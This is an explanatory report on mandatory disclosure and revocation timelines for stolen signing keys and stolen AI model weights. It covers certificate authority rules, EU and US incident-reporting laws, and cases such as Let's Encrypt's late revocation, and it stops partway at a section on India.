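# Mandatory disclosure timelines for compromised cryptographic keys and model weights

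## Keys, weights and the timeline of a compromise

A mandatory disclosure timeline is a rule that gives an organisation a fixed time to report a security failure. Such rules now cover both the private keys that organisations use to sign certificates, software and logins, and the weights of advanced AI models. Both are computer files, which a thief steals by copying. The owner's copy still works, so months can pass before anyone notices the theft. The owner's options after a theft differ sharply between keys and weights, as does the benefit of reporting it early.

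### What a signing key does

Signing keys come in pairs. The owner keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature for a piece of data. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it. A valid signature therefore shows that the data has not changed since signing and that the signer had the private key, but not that the signer was its rightful owner. Barker and Barker (2025) explain in *Recommendation for Key Management*, draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that someone who steals a private key can sign false information that passes as genuine, and that everything signed with that key becomes suspect.

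A public key alone does not identify its owner, so a certificate binds the key to a website, company or person. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking the applicant. For websites, these signatures form a chain, which the Certificate Transparency project describes in its guide to the system. Makers of browsers and operating systems each run a root programme, which decides which CAs their software trusts, and they ship those CAs' root certificates with the software. A CA uses its root key to sign intermediate CA certificates, and the keys of those intermediates to sign the certificates of individual websites. When a person opens a site, the site sends its own certificate and the intermediate one, and the browser checks each signature in the chain up to a root it already holds. The person and the browser are both relying parties, meaning that they depend on the signature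 and are exposed if somebody else has the key.

The layout keeps the most valuable key out of daily use. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA, keeps its root key offline and issues website certificates only from intermediates. The harm from a theft depends on which key in the chain is stolen. A thief with a website's key can impersonate that one site if they can also divert its traffic. A thief with an intermediate's key can issue certificates for sites that never dealt with the CA. Sectigo, another CA, says a compromised intermediate affects only the certificates issued under it. That is true of the repair work, but in the meantime the thief could impersonate other sites too. Theft of a root key is the worst case. The thief can forge both certificates and revocation lists until everyone who uses the infrastructure installs a new root certificate, a job that Barker and Barker call expensive.

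Software signing works on the same principle. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018) describes three roles. A developer hands finished code to a signer, who guards the private key and usually has a CA-issued certificate for the matching public key. A verifier, often part of the operating system, then checks the signature on the user's machine. A separate timestamp authority may add a signed record of when the code was signed.

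When a user logs in to an online service, an identity server checks the password and issues a login token, a small signed file that names the user. The mail or storage server then checks the token's signature instead of the password and lets the user in. Anyone who holds the identity server's signing key can create tokens for any account the key covers, without needing a password.

### Revocation and Certificate Transparency

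The owner of a stolen key can generate a new pair and get a new certificate. But browsers would go on accepting the old certificate until it expired, so the certificate authority (CA) revokes it by publishing a statement that nobody should trust it any longer.

Getting that statement to every browser has proved hard, so whether a revocation protected someone has depended a good deal on which browser they had. Mozilla's *CRLite*, an August 2025 post about Firefox's revocation system, explains that a browser can either ask an authority about each certificate it encounters or keep a list of revoked ones. Asking revealed to the authority which sites a person was visiting and delayed connections by a median of 100 milliseconds. The complete lists ran to about 300 megabytes, too much to download every day, so Google's Chrome received a hand-picked selection of some 35,000 revocations out of four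 million, or about 1%. Firefox on desktop computers now gets all of them in a compressed form that takes 300 kilobytes a day and refreshes every 12 hours.

McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, still calls revocation unreliable and writes that many relying parties stay vulnerable until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days with Let's Encrypt's ordinary certificates. The two accounts are compatible, because Mozilla reports success in one browser and McPherrin is judging the web as a whole. His answer is shorter lifetimes, and Let's Encrypt now offers certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week, to site owners who opt in. Housley, Okubo and Mandel (2024), in *No Revocation Available for X.509 Public Key Certificates*, consider revocation pointless for certificates this short, since they expire before anyone could "detect, report,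 and distribute" the news of a compromise. The industry is also shortening certificate lifetimes, but more slowly. The security company Palo Alto Networks gives 47 days as the maximum for website certificates by 2029.

Expiry suits software less well, because people run programs for years after they are signed, so the date of the theft matters. The CA Entrust explains that if a CA sets the revocation date just before the first suspect signature, programs timestamped before that date remain trusted and later ones do not. Malware can stay trusted if the date is too late, and legitimate software stops working if it is too early. The certificate standard, quoted in the documentation of the software maker Devart, has a separate field for when the key was known or suspected to be compromised, as distinct from when the CA processed the revocation.

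Disclosure cannot start until somebody knows there is a problem. Wrongly issued certificates used to take a while to discover, and the Certificate Transparency project describes a significant lag between a bad certificate and a CA's response to it. The project addresses this with public logs. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a preliminary version to several logs, and each log returns a signed timestamp that commits its operator to publish the entry, usually within 24 hours. Chrome and Safari require at least two of these timestamps. Log operators can add entries but cannot delete or alter them without detection, and anyone may run a monitor that watches for new ones. A company that subscribes to a monitor gets an alert when a certificate for its domain appears, including one it did not request.

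The logs record certificates, not how people use them. A thief who copies a website's key and uses it with the site's existing certificate leaves no new entry. Forged login tokens and malware signed with a stolen software key do not appear in the logs either.

### What model weights are, and why nobody can recall them

A trained AI model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Customers normally reach a commercial model through the developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, without the developer's servers or controls, and train it further to suit themselves.

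A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. RAND (2024), an American research institute, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Both the figures and the models are old, but they show the scale of the saving. To run the stolen weights, the thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together. RAND thinks it might be possible to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

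Model weights are easier to defend than cryptographic keys in only one respect, their size. A modern signing key can be 256 bits (32 bytes) long and fit on a slip of paper. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, and RAND argues that this makes it easier to monitor or prevent unauthorised copying of them out of the developer's systems.

Once a copy is out, though, a stolen signing key is easier to neutralize than stolen weights. The key is useful only while other people's software accepts its signatures. Revocation withdraws that acceptance, though imperfectly, and it does not undo what the thief has already done (malware already installed stays installed). Stolen weights work without anyone's acceptance, so the copy will run exactly as it did before even if the developer fixes the vulnerability, dismisses the culprit and trains a better model. Even if the police seized one copy,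 nobody could be sure it was the only one. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly.

### Leaks, thefts and keys that were never safe

A compromise can take several forms. In an accidental leak, someone with legitimate access puts the secret where outsiders can find it, for instance by publishing a private key with a program's source code. In a theft, an intruder or insider takes it deliberately. A leak often leaves a record of when the file became public, but a careful thief leaves so little evidence that investigators may never establish when the theft happened.

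A weakly generated key can be compromised without anyone stealing it. If the software that creates keys has a flaw, an outsider who knows the flaw can sometimes calculate the private key from the public one. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Reasons*, its guidance to CAs, treats this as key compromise and gives the example of weak keys from the Debian operating system. Such a key was unsafe from the day it was created, and a single flaw can affect many owners who have done nothing wrong and have no break-in to discover. Weights have no real counterpart to this. RAND points out that an attacker would need the computing power, data and methods used in the original training to reproduce them without copying them.

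Attackers can also get malware signed without obtaining the key. The firm Encryption Consulting contrasts a leaked key at the hardware maker D-Link with the break-in at the software company SolarWinds, where a compromised build system produced malware signed with a legitimately obtained certificate. A reporting rule limited to stolen keys would not cover the SolarWinds break-in.

### Five moments

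Five dates are enough to describe most compromises:

- **t0**: someone else obtains the secret, or becomes able to calculate it.
- **t1**: the holder learns of this.
- **t2**: the holder tells an authority.
- **t3**: the people at risk hear about it.
- **t4**: those people have protection, for example because their browsers now reject the certificate.

The exposure window is t4 − t0, and it is the sum of four delays:

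t4 − t0 = (t1 − t0) + (t2 − t1) + (t3 − t2) + (t4 − t3)

Most legal deadlines limit only the second of these, t2 − t1. The rule that CAs must revoke a website certificate within 24 hours of getting evidence of key compromise is unusual because it sets a deadline for protection itself. The order of events can also change. Barker and Barker require anyone who suspects a compromise to report it, not just the key's owner. If an outsider finds a key on a public forum and writes about it there, the people at risk may know before the holder does.

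Notification is a report to an authority or an affected party and may stay confidential, while public disclosure is a statement that anyone can read. A company can meet its deadline at t2 while its customers go on trusting the stolen key, because the law required nothing more. For signing keys, public disclosure often has to serve as t3, since the relying parties may be everyone with a browser and no one has their contact details. Revocation is also a partial disclosure. The entry is public, but Mozilla found that roughly half of all revocations carried no reason, so a reader of the list often cannot tell a theft from a routine revocation.

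Suppose a thief copies a company's signing key on day 0, and the company discovers the theft on day 60. It waits as long as the law allows, then tells the authority and its customers on the same day, and the customers are protected seven days later. The customers are exposed for 60 + 15 + 7 = 82 days under a 15-day deadline and 60 + 3 + 7 = 70 days under a 72-hour deadline. The shorter deadline is a fifth as long, but it shortens the exposure by only 12 days, or about 15%.

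| Case | Discovery | Notice | Protection | Saved against the first case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-day deadline | day 60 | day 75 | day 82 | – |
| 72-hour deadline | day 60 | day 63 | day 70 | 12 days |
| Notice on the day of discovery | day 60 | day 60 | day 67 | 15 days |
| 15-day deadline, protection one day after notice | day 60 | day 75 | day 76 | 6 days |
| 15-day deadline, discovery in half the time | day 30 | day 45 | day 52 | 30 days |

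No deadline can bring this window below 67 days, but halving the time to discovery brings it to 52 days under the laxer rule. A short certificate lifetime could shorten it further, provided that the company changed its key at renewal and the thief could not steal the new one too. A website certificate limited to 47 days would have expired before the company noticed the theft.

The result depends on the 60 days the company took to discover the theft. Had it discovered the theft on day 2, the same change of deadline would have halved the window, from 24 days to 12. Strict deadlines therefore help most when organisations detect thefts quickly. The reductions in the table also assume that customers are told at the same time as the authority. If the authority keeps the report to itself and takes no action, an earlier t2 does not change t4.

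For stolen weights, t0 to t3 keep their meaning, but t4 is harder to pin down because the stolen copy never expires and no update reaches it. The closest equivalent is the day when other defences, such as repairs to the computer systems the model could help attack, have made the copy tolerably harmless, though for some uses of a model this may never happen.

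## The web certificate rules: revocation within 24 hours and public incident reports

The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* sets the 24-hour deadline for revoking a website certificate. The Forum is a voluntary association of CAs and makers of browsers and similar software, and it cannot punish anyone. Its requirements bind CAs because the root programmes enforce them, and a CA that the main browsers distrust has very little to sell. Version 2.2.8 took effect on 16 June 2026. The Forum has held several more votes since then, up to late October, but none of the ballot titles concerns revocation deadlines.

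### One day, five days or seven

Under the requirements, a private key is compromised once an unauthorised person has learned its value or had access to it. Nobody has to show that the person used the key. The CA's 24 hours start when it obtains evidence of this, which may be long after the theft (t0) and some time after the holder found out (t1). The holder must ask for revocation "promptly", a word with no number attached. These are the main limits:

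| What the CA has learned | Time to revoke |
|---|---|
| An unauthorised person has had a website's private key | 24 hours |
| Anyone can easily calculate the private key from the public key | 24 hours |
| The CA's check of who controls the domain was unreliable | 24 hours |
| The holder wants the certificate revoked, or never authorised it | 24 hours |
| A proven attack exposes the key, or the method that generated it was flawed | 5 days |
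| Someone misused the certificate | 5 days |
| The certificate contains an error or breaks the CA's own policy | 5 days |
| An unauthorised person has had an intermediate's private key | 7 days |
| Any problem with a website certificate that lasts 7 days or less | no duty to revoke |

The rules recommend revocation within 24 hours even for the five-day items, some of which are more serious than the longer limit suggests. A CA can take up to five days to revoke a certificate when it has evidence of misuse, or when it learns of an attack that exposes the customer's key, unless the attack makes the key easy to calculate.

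The exemption in the last row covers Let's Encrypt's 160-hour certificates. A thief who steals the key to one of them on its first day may be able to use it for most of a week, and the CA does not have to revoke the certificate. With a longer certificate, revocation could stop the thief within a day, but only if somebody reports the theft and the victim's browser learns of the revocation. The Forum has in effect accepted a fixed limit of a week instead of a shorter limit that often fails.

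The tiers date from 2018. Before then, a CA had 24 hours to revoke a certificate for any of the 15 listed problems. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC006*, which Wayne Thayer of Mozilla proposed, kept that limit for the most critical problems and gave CAs up to five days for many others. Thayer argued that customers who could not replace a certificate in time might suffer "undue harm" when nobody was about to misuse it. All 23 CAs and all five software makers that voted were in favour. The proposal to relax the rule came from a browser maker, although browser makers are usually seen as stricter than CAs.

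Other parts of the ballot made the rules stricter. CAs had to publish their reporting instructions in a standard place and answer each report within 24 hours. Thayer also required revocation within 24 hours if there was evidence that the CA's check of who controls a domain should not be relied on, a trigger that later caused a great deal of trouble. But he removed another trigger, "misleading" information in a certificate, because it was so subjective that a CA could use it to justify censorship.

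The Forum's 2018 ballot gave CAs five days to revoke certificates whose keys an outsider can calculate, such as the weak Debian keys. The Forum has since shortened the limit to 24 hours, which makes more sense because the holder of such a key is at least as exposed as someone whose key was stolen.

### Why the more dangerous key gets more time

After a key theft, a CA has one day to revoke a website's certificate but seven days to revoke an intermediate certificate. The requirements contain no explanation for the difference, and Ballot SC006 restated the limit without comment.

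The likely reason is the disruption that revocation would cause. Revoking a website's certificate affects the sites named in it, whereas revoking an intermediate makes browsers reject every certificate underneath it. The CA then needs another intermediate before it can replace its customers' certificates, perhaps millions of them. The root key also normally has to sign the revocation, and because CAs keep root keys offline, authorised staff must gather at a secure site to use it.

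None of this helps relying parties, who may be exposed for seven times as long to a key that can do far more damage. The seven-day limit is tolerable because it applies only to the CA, and in a bad case browser makers may act sooner. They can block an intermediate, or a whole CA, with a software update, as they did to the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011.

### From report to revocation

Suppose a researcher finds a website's private key in a public code repository. The requirements allow any third party to file what the Forum calls a certificate problem report. She finds the CA's instructions in section 1.5.2 of its practice statement, the document in which a CA describes how it operates. She then sends the CA the certificate's details and proof that she has the key. The CA must be able to respond at any time.

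The CA has 24 hours to investigate, send its preliminary findings to both the researcher and the website, and revoke the certificate, giving keyCompromise as the reason. Mozilla also requires the CA to revoke every other certificate that uses the same key, including those of other customers. If the CA later establishes that the compromise happened before the revocation date on its revocation list, Mozilla wants it to change that date to an earlier one.

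For lesser problems, the CA can choose a revocation date within the limit by weighing the severity of the problem against the disruption and considering who is complaining. Under the requirements, for example, a police complaint about a criminal website should count for more than a complaint from a shopper whose goods never arrived. The CA has hardly any time to weigh these factors when a key is stolen.

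The duty to inform the website can cause problems because the certificate's holder is sometimes the one abusing it. According to the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 66 Meeting in Warsaw, Poland* (2025), members discussed loosening the duty so that a CA would not have to alert a suspect, especially when the police are involved.

### Proving possession without handing over the key

The researcher could prove her point by emailing the private key to the CA, but then more people would have it. A signature does the job without that risk. The CA picks a fresh random message m, the researcher computes a signature s with the private key, and the CA checks s with the public key in the certificate:

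s = Sign(private key, m)

Verify(public key, m, s) = true

A valid signature proves that a researcher has the key without revealing it. The message should be new each time, because the researcher could otherwise pass on an old signature that the rightful owner made for some other purpose. Mozilla notes that no standard method exists but suggests signing a random message. The researcher can also send the revocation request through ACME, the protocol that many sites use to obtain certificates automatically, and sign the request with the certificate's own key.

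An ordinary certificate signing request, the file a site sends to a CA when it applies for a certificate, is not enough to prove that a key is compromised, even though it is normally signed with the private key. Mozilla explains the danger with two customers of the same CA, Alice and Eve. Alice stores her signing request on a public website, which is harmless in itself. Eve copies the request and uses it to apply for a certificate for her own domain. CAs do not have to check that an applicant holds the private key, so Eve may get a certificate containing Alice's public key. She then reports that "her" key is compromised. If the CA accepted her report and revoked every certificate with that key, Alice's site would go down.

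Mozilla therefore lets the CA revoke only Eve's own certificates until somebody proves they have the key. An outsider who has found a key can prove it in a moment, so the requirement barely slows honest reports.

### Twenty-eight minutes late

Let's Encrypt missed the deadline by 28 minutes in April 2020. *Let's Encrypt*, mpalmer's complaint on Mozilla's public bug tracker, documents the delay almost to the second. Twelve emails reached the CA's reporting address at 07:51 UTC on Sunday, 5 April. Each reported one compromised key and linked to a statement of the compromise, signed with that key. The statements used the file format of a certificate signing request but were created specifically to report the compromise, so they were not open to Eve's trick.

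Nobody at Let's Encrypt picked up the emails. An automatic reminder went out at 19:04, and staff began to investigate at 21:30, 13 hours and 39 minutes into the 24-hour limit. They were building tools for this kind of work and decided to process the new reports alongside it. They then miscalculated the time and missed the deadline, revoking 24 certificates at 08:19 on Monday.

The 24-hour limit ran from when the emails arrived, whether or not anyone had read them. There was more argument about which time counted as the moment of revocation. A commenter questioned whether the revocation time in the CA's own records was sufficient evidence of a failure. mpalmer replied with results from a program that had been querying Let's Encrypt's servers about each certificate. The servers still returned "good" at 08:16 and first returned "revoked" at 08:20. Under section 4.9.5 of the requirements, the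 limit runs from receipt of the report to "published revocation", so a decision inside the CA does not satisfy it. The preliminary findings were also late, arriving from about 09:07, but mpalmer considered that minor compared with the late revocations.

Let's Encrypt agreed that it was late. It added an alert that pages the on-call engineer when a report has been unassigned for 11 hours, and another for backup staff at 14 hours.

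Even after a CA publishes a revocation, it can take days to protect people. The CA's signed answer about a certificate's status may remain valid for up to ten days, so a thief who saved a "good" answer just before the revocation could keep showing it to any browser that accepts stored answers.

Martijn Katerbarg of the CA Sectigo has proposed *Draft Ballot SC-XX*, most of which Google's Chrome root programme wrote. It would change both when the revocation deadlines start and what counts as meeting them. The draft defines revocation as publishing a certificate's status. It also gives the CA up to 24 hours to decide whether a report is "actionable", meaning that it identifies a valid certificate and gives a ground for action. The existing deadlines would begin only after that decision, so a stolen key could stay trusted for 48 hours after a report. A literal reading of the draft allows 72 hours,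 because the existing 24-hour period need only start within 24 hours of the decision.

Katerbarg justifies the change by arguing that poor reports waste time. In one incident, the reporter deliberately withheld the serial numbers of the faulty certificates. That is a fair reason to define a usable report, but a weak reason to give a CA an extra day when the report includes a valid signature from the stolen key, which software can check in seconds. The CA/Browser Forum (2026) recorded that Katerbarg was still finalising the text in May 2026, and no ballot with that title had appeared on the Forum's list by late October.

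### Public incident reports

A CA that breaks the rules has a second duty, to account for the failure in public. Twenty-eight minutes were enough to require this of Let's Encrypt. Its report, posted under mpalmer's complaint, followed the format of the time:

- how the CA learned of the problem
- a timeline of what it did
- whether it had stopped issuing certificates with the same fault
- a list of every certificate affected
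- how the mistake happened and why nobody had caught it
- what the CA would change, and by when.

The root programmes check these answers, and anyone else can too. One reader pointed out that Let's Encrypt had given no dates for its changes, then accepted that Let's Encrypt had already made them.

The programmes have since adopted common guidelines through the Common CA Database (CCADB), their shared register of CAs, and Mozilla's policy requires CAs to follow them. A CA must now submit a preliminary report within days of learning of an incident and a full one within weeks. The full report must include a root cause analysis and a list of corrective actions with dates, and the CA is expected to answer questions the public posts underneath.

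A CA must publish an incident report only when the CA itself fails to follow the rules, and the theft of a customer's key does not count as such a failure. If Let's Encrypt had revoked those 24 certificates half an hour earlier, it would not have had to report on them publicly. The only trace would have been entries on a revocation list with the reason keyCompromise, which do not show how the keys leaked or how long they had been exposed. The system therefore produces very little evidence about stolen keys, although it documents slow CAs well.

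The Forum has separate requirements for software signing. When a developer's key is stolen, the CA must revoke the certificate on a similar timetable, and it must also choose the revocation date.

### Enforcement by distrust

The most severe penalty a root programme can impose is to stop trusting a CA, as happened in 2024 to Entrust, one of the older commercial CAs. Entrust had issued thousands of certificates with technical errors and delayed revoking many of them, arguing that the errors were harmless and that revocation would disrupt its customers. In June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates by default later that year. Google cited a pattern of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, which it had tracked through Entrust's public incident reports. Mozilla then made a similar decision.

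Although nobody had stolen an Entrust key, the root programmes reasoned that a CA that could not revoke on time for a small fault, or explain itself convincingly afterwards, might do no better in an emergency. Chrome continued to accept the certificates Entrust had already issued, so websites could switch to another CA without going offline, and the penalty fell mostly on Entrust.

Distrust is such a drastic penalty that it is hard to use for a single late revocation, and Let's Encrypt was not distrusted for its 28-minute delay. It works mainly as a threat against CAs that repeatedly miss deadlines. The incident reports make that threat credible, since without them the root programmes would have trouble showing a pattern.

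### The objection from hospitals and banks

When a CA revokes a certificate before its owner has installed a new one, browsers that check revocation block visitors from the site. Replacing a certificate takes minutes at a company that has automated the job, but it can take days at a hospital or bank where staff install certificates by hand on many machines and need approval for each change.

In July 2024, DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, discovered that one of its methods for checking who controls a domain had for years omitted an underscore from a technical record. Without the underscore, someone who could create subdomains on a shared service might in principle have passed the check for the whole domain. The risk was remote, but the error required revocation within 24 hours under a rule that Ballot SC006, which a DigiCert employee had endorsed, added in 2018. DigiCert announced that it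 would revoke tens of thousands of certificates within a day. Alegeus, which handles payments for health benefits, obtained a temporary order from a federal court in Utah against the revocation of its certificates. DigiCert then gave customers with critical services a few more days.

The objection is strongest when the fault is clerical. In Warsaw in October 2025, Dimitris Zacharopoulos, of the Greek CA HARICA, described a CA whose certificates were valid for one second longer than its own policy allowed. The certificates met all the Forum's requirements, and would not have had to be revoked if another CA had issued them. He proposed allowing up to 90 days for revocation in such cases, though he called the figure a placeholder. He also worried that CAs would stop promising more than the minimum if they had to revoke certificates whenever they fell short of those promises.

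The CA/Browser Forum minutes record firm opposition from Clint Wilson of Apple and a participant named only as Ryan. Ryan argued that outsiders rely on a CA's policy to judge its risks, so the policy loses value if breaking it has few consequences. He saw revocation as a way to contain risk, not as a punishment, and said nobody had shown how a longer period would make users safer. Clint Wilson added that a CA could grossly violate its own policy, and do harm, without breaching the Forum's requirements. Ben Wilson of Mozilla took a middle position. He favoured a limit shorter than 90 days and asked for a definition of genuine harm, which he expected to be the hardest part.

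Zacharopoulos has the stronger argument about the extra second, which put nobody at risk. But he proposed more time only for breaches of a CA's own policy, not for stolen keys. If the hospital's key is stolen, every extra hour before revocation gives the thief another hour to impersonate the hospital to its patients. DigiCert's case is harder because an unreliable check might have let an impostor obtain a certificate, and DigiCert could not rule that out for tens of thousands of certificates in a day.

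The root programmes have responded to critics by arguing that replacement should become routine. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum (2025) voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate in stages from 398 days to 47. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. By then, hardly anyone will want to replace certificates by hand. *Discussion Period Begins*, the message that opened debate on the ballot, argued that shorter lifetimes would let the whole system respond quickly if someone found a weakness in an algorithm or a software library.

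Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage from thefts that nobody reports. If a theft is equally likely on any day of a certificate's life, the thief has, on average, half the lifetime left. That is 199 days for a 398-day certificate and about 24 for a 47-day one, as long as the site changes its key at each renewal.

A second measure has required each CA since 1 December 2025 to state in its published practices that it has a plan for mass revocation, tests it and keeps improving it. The CA/Browser Forum (2025) passed this requirement by ballot in July 2025. Mass revocations still happen. SSL.com's *Compliance Update* (2026) concerns one that followed an incident dated 3 April 2026.

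A CA's plan does little for a bank whose business partners have programmed their systems to accept one particular certificate, because the partners have to make changes too. Automation will probably shrink this group but not eliminate it. In Warsaw, Ben Wilson raised the possibility of having browsers react differently depending on the reason for revocation. A browser could refuse to connect if the reason was keyCompromise, but show a warning that the user can click past if the reason was administrative. Hospitals would then stay reachable during a clean-up like DigiCert's, and stolen keys would still be blocked.

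That would work only if the reasons were accurate, and about half of revocations include no reason. Zacharopoulos thought that customers given a list of technical codes probably choose at random. Another participant, Wendy, objected to the principle because she thought a browser should reject a revoked certificate whatever the reason.

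## Cybersecurity laws that apply when a signing key is stolen

The certificate rules set deadlines for CAs. A company whose key was stolen must request revocation "promptly", but the rules don't require it to tell anyone else. Any duty to tell a government comes from general cybersecurity law, which rarely mentions keys. These laws define a reportable incident by its effects, such as financial loss or malicious code on a customer's machine, so a company has to work out what a thief could do with the key before it knows whether it must report the theft.

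### NIS2: cloud services and certificate authorities

The EU's main law on cyber incidents is a directive called NIS2, which each member state has to write into its own law. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, plus some smaller ones. After a "significant" incident, an organisation reports in three stages:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident
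- a notification within 72 hours, with a first assessment of how bad it is
- a final report within one month of that notification.

The reports go to a national authority or to the country's CSIRT (computer security incident response team), a public body that also helps victims. According to the copy of the directive on Springlex (2022), an unofficial legal site, the CSIRT should answer an early warning within 24 hours where possible. An organisation still dealing with the incident after a month sends a progress report instead of the final report, which is then due within a month of the organisation finishing that work.

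Whether a key theft is "significant" depends on who held the key. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) sets detailed tests for cloud companies, CAs, online marketplaces and several other digital businesses. Some tests apply to all of these businesses, and a theft can meet them before anyone misuses the key. One covers an incident "capable of causing" a direct loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. The cost of investigators, overtime and replacement software counts towards that loss, so the clean-up after a key theft could meet this test on its own.

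Another test covers the exfiltration of trade secrets. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A private key arguably qualifies, since it is worthless once everyone has it, though a court might find that a key only protects valuable things and has no commercial value itself. Model weights would fit the definition more clearly, but the test would apply only if the developer were a business on the list.

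A cloud company must report any suspected malicious act that compromises the confidentiality of data related to its service, however few customers it affects. If someone steals the key that signs its login tokens, as happened to Microsoft in 2023, the company must report the theft even if the thief never forges a token. But if an employee publishes the key by accident, the company has to report the leak only if it meets one of the general tests or affects more than 5% of the company's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller.

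CAs count as "trust service providers" and have less time to report than anyone else under NIS2. They must send the full notification, as well as the early warning, within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident that affects their trust services. An incident is significant if compromised data affects more than 100 users or relying parties in the EU, or more than 0.1% of them if that is fewer. Anyone with a browser can be a relying party, so a thief who uses an intermediate's key would affect more than 100 almost at once.

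The wording is less helpful if the thief has not used the key. The general tests cover what an incident is "capable of causing", whereas the 100-person test requires "an impact". A CA could argue that an unused key has had no impact on anybody, so the test written for CAs is, oddly, less clear than the general ones. The CA would probably still have to report the theft because of the likely cost.

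A CA with a stolen intermediate key therefore has 24 hours to tell the authorities and, under the CA/Browser Forum's rules, seven days to revoke the certificate. For up to six days, the authorities could know about a stolen key that every browser still trusts. The early notice helps only if the CSIRT warns the browser makers.

Under the directive's text on EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's official law database, the maximum fine depends on whether an organisation is classed as "essential" or "important". For essential organisations, each country must set the maximum at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For important ones, the figures are €7 million and 1.4%. Failing to notify a significant incident always counts as a serious infringement. If an essential company ignores an order to report, authorities can seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned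 from managing it.

### The Cyber Resilience Act: makers of software and devices

A company that only sells software for customers to install is usually outside NIS2, but since 11 September 2026 it has had reporting duties under the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Act covers hardware and software that connects to another device or a network. Most of its rules on building secure products don't apply until December 2027, but Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that the reporting duties also cover products sold before 11 September 2026.

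A manufacturer must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and "severe" incidents that affect a product's security. Under the definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions. It is also severe if it has led, or is "capable of leading", to malicious code in the product or on a user's systems.

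A stolen code-signing key fits the law's provision on malicious code well, because a thief can use it to make malware pass as the company's own software. The provision covers what an incident could lead to, so the company cannot wait for malware to appear before reporting the theft.

There are two arguments against this reading. The first is that the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its start, give the example of an attacker who has already put malicious code into a company's update channel, while a thief with only the key still has to get malware onto someone's computer, by email for instance. But that attack is still possible, and "capable of leading" sets a low bar. The second argument is better. If the thief copied an encrypted key file and does not have the password, the theft may not yet be capable of leading to anything. A company relying on this argument would need to be very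 sure that the thief could not guess or obtain the password.

Because the Act does not name keys, it also covers cases like SolarWinds, where the attackers got their malware signed without taking the key. It deals less well with keys that were weak from the start. If a researcher finds that a company's product generates private keys that outsiders can calculate, the flaw is a vulnerability, but the company has to report it only if someone is exploiting it, and the recitals exempt flaws found through good-faith research. The CA/Browser Forum's rules, however, require a CA to revoke a website certificate with such a key within 24 hours, regardless of who found the weakness or why.

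The timetable for a severe incident resembles NIS2's: an early warning within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. The manufacturer submits all three through one online platform, which passes them to a national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

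### The United States: investors first, the cyber agency later

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must describe a cyber incident in a public filing within four business days of deciding that it is "material", which roughly means that a reasonable investor would care about it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) added this requirement in 2023 as Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. The company must decide whether the incident is material "without unreasonable delay" after discovering it.

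The SEC's definition of an incident includes a copied key, because it covers any unauthorised event that jeopardises the confidentiality of information on a company's systems. But a company has to file only if the incident is material, and the theft of a key that signs a minor product might never be. In the filing, the company describes the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It may leave out technical details that would hinder its response, so it need not disclose that a key was involved. The US Attorney General can delay a filing that would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

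There is no fixed fine for missing an Item 1.05 deadline. In October 2024 the SEC settled with four companies for between $990,000 and $4 million each over misleading descriptions of breaches linked to SolarWinds. Those cases were not about late filing, but they give some idea of the possible size of a penalty.

The second American law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, or CIRCIA. It would require companies in 16 sectors to tell CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about a substantial incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened. A company that pays a ransom would have 24 hours to report the payment. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

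None of this binds private companies yet, so in December 2026 a company with a stolen key does not have to report it to CISA, although it may do so voluntarily. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for a final rule, and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that the review was still open on 11 November. US law normally requires a rule this costly to wait 60 days after publication before it takes effect, so even if CISA had published the rule the next day, it could not have applied until January.

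If the final rule keeps the proposed test, it will be unclear whether a copied signing key counts as a reportable incident. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that an incident must "actually jeopardize" information or a system, so suspecting that someone could have reached the key is not enough. A confirmed copy meets this requirement because the key is no longer confidential. But the incident must also be substantial, for example because it causes a substantial loss of confidentiality. The proposal does not specify whether that depends on how much information a thief took or on what the thief could do with it, which matters for a key because it is a tiny file. CISA could resolve this by listing a stolen signing key as an example of a substantial incident.

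The law's enforcement powers are modest. If a company fails to report, CISA can request information, then issue a subpoena, and then have the Justice Department take the company to court.

### India: six hours

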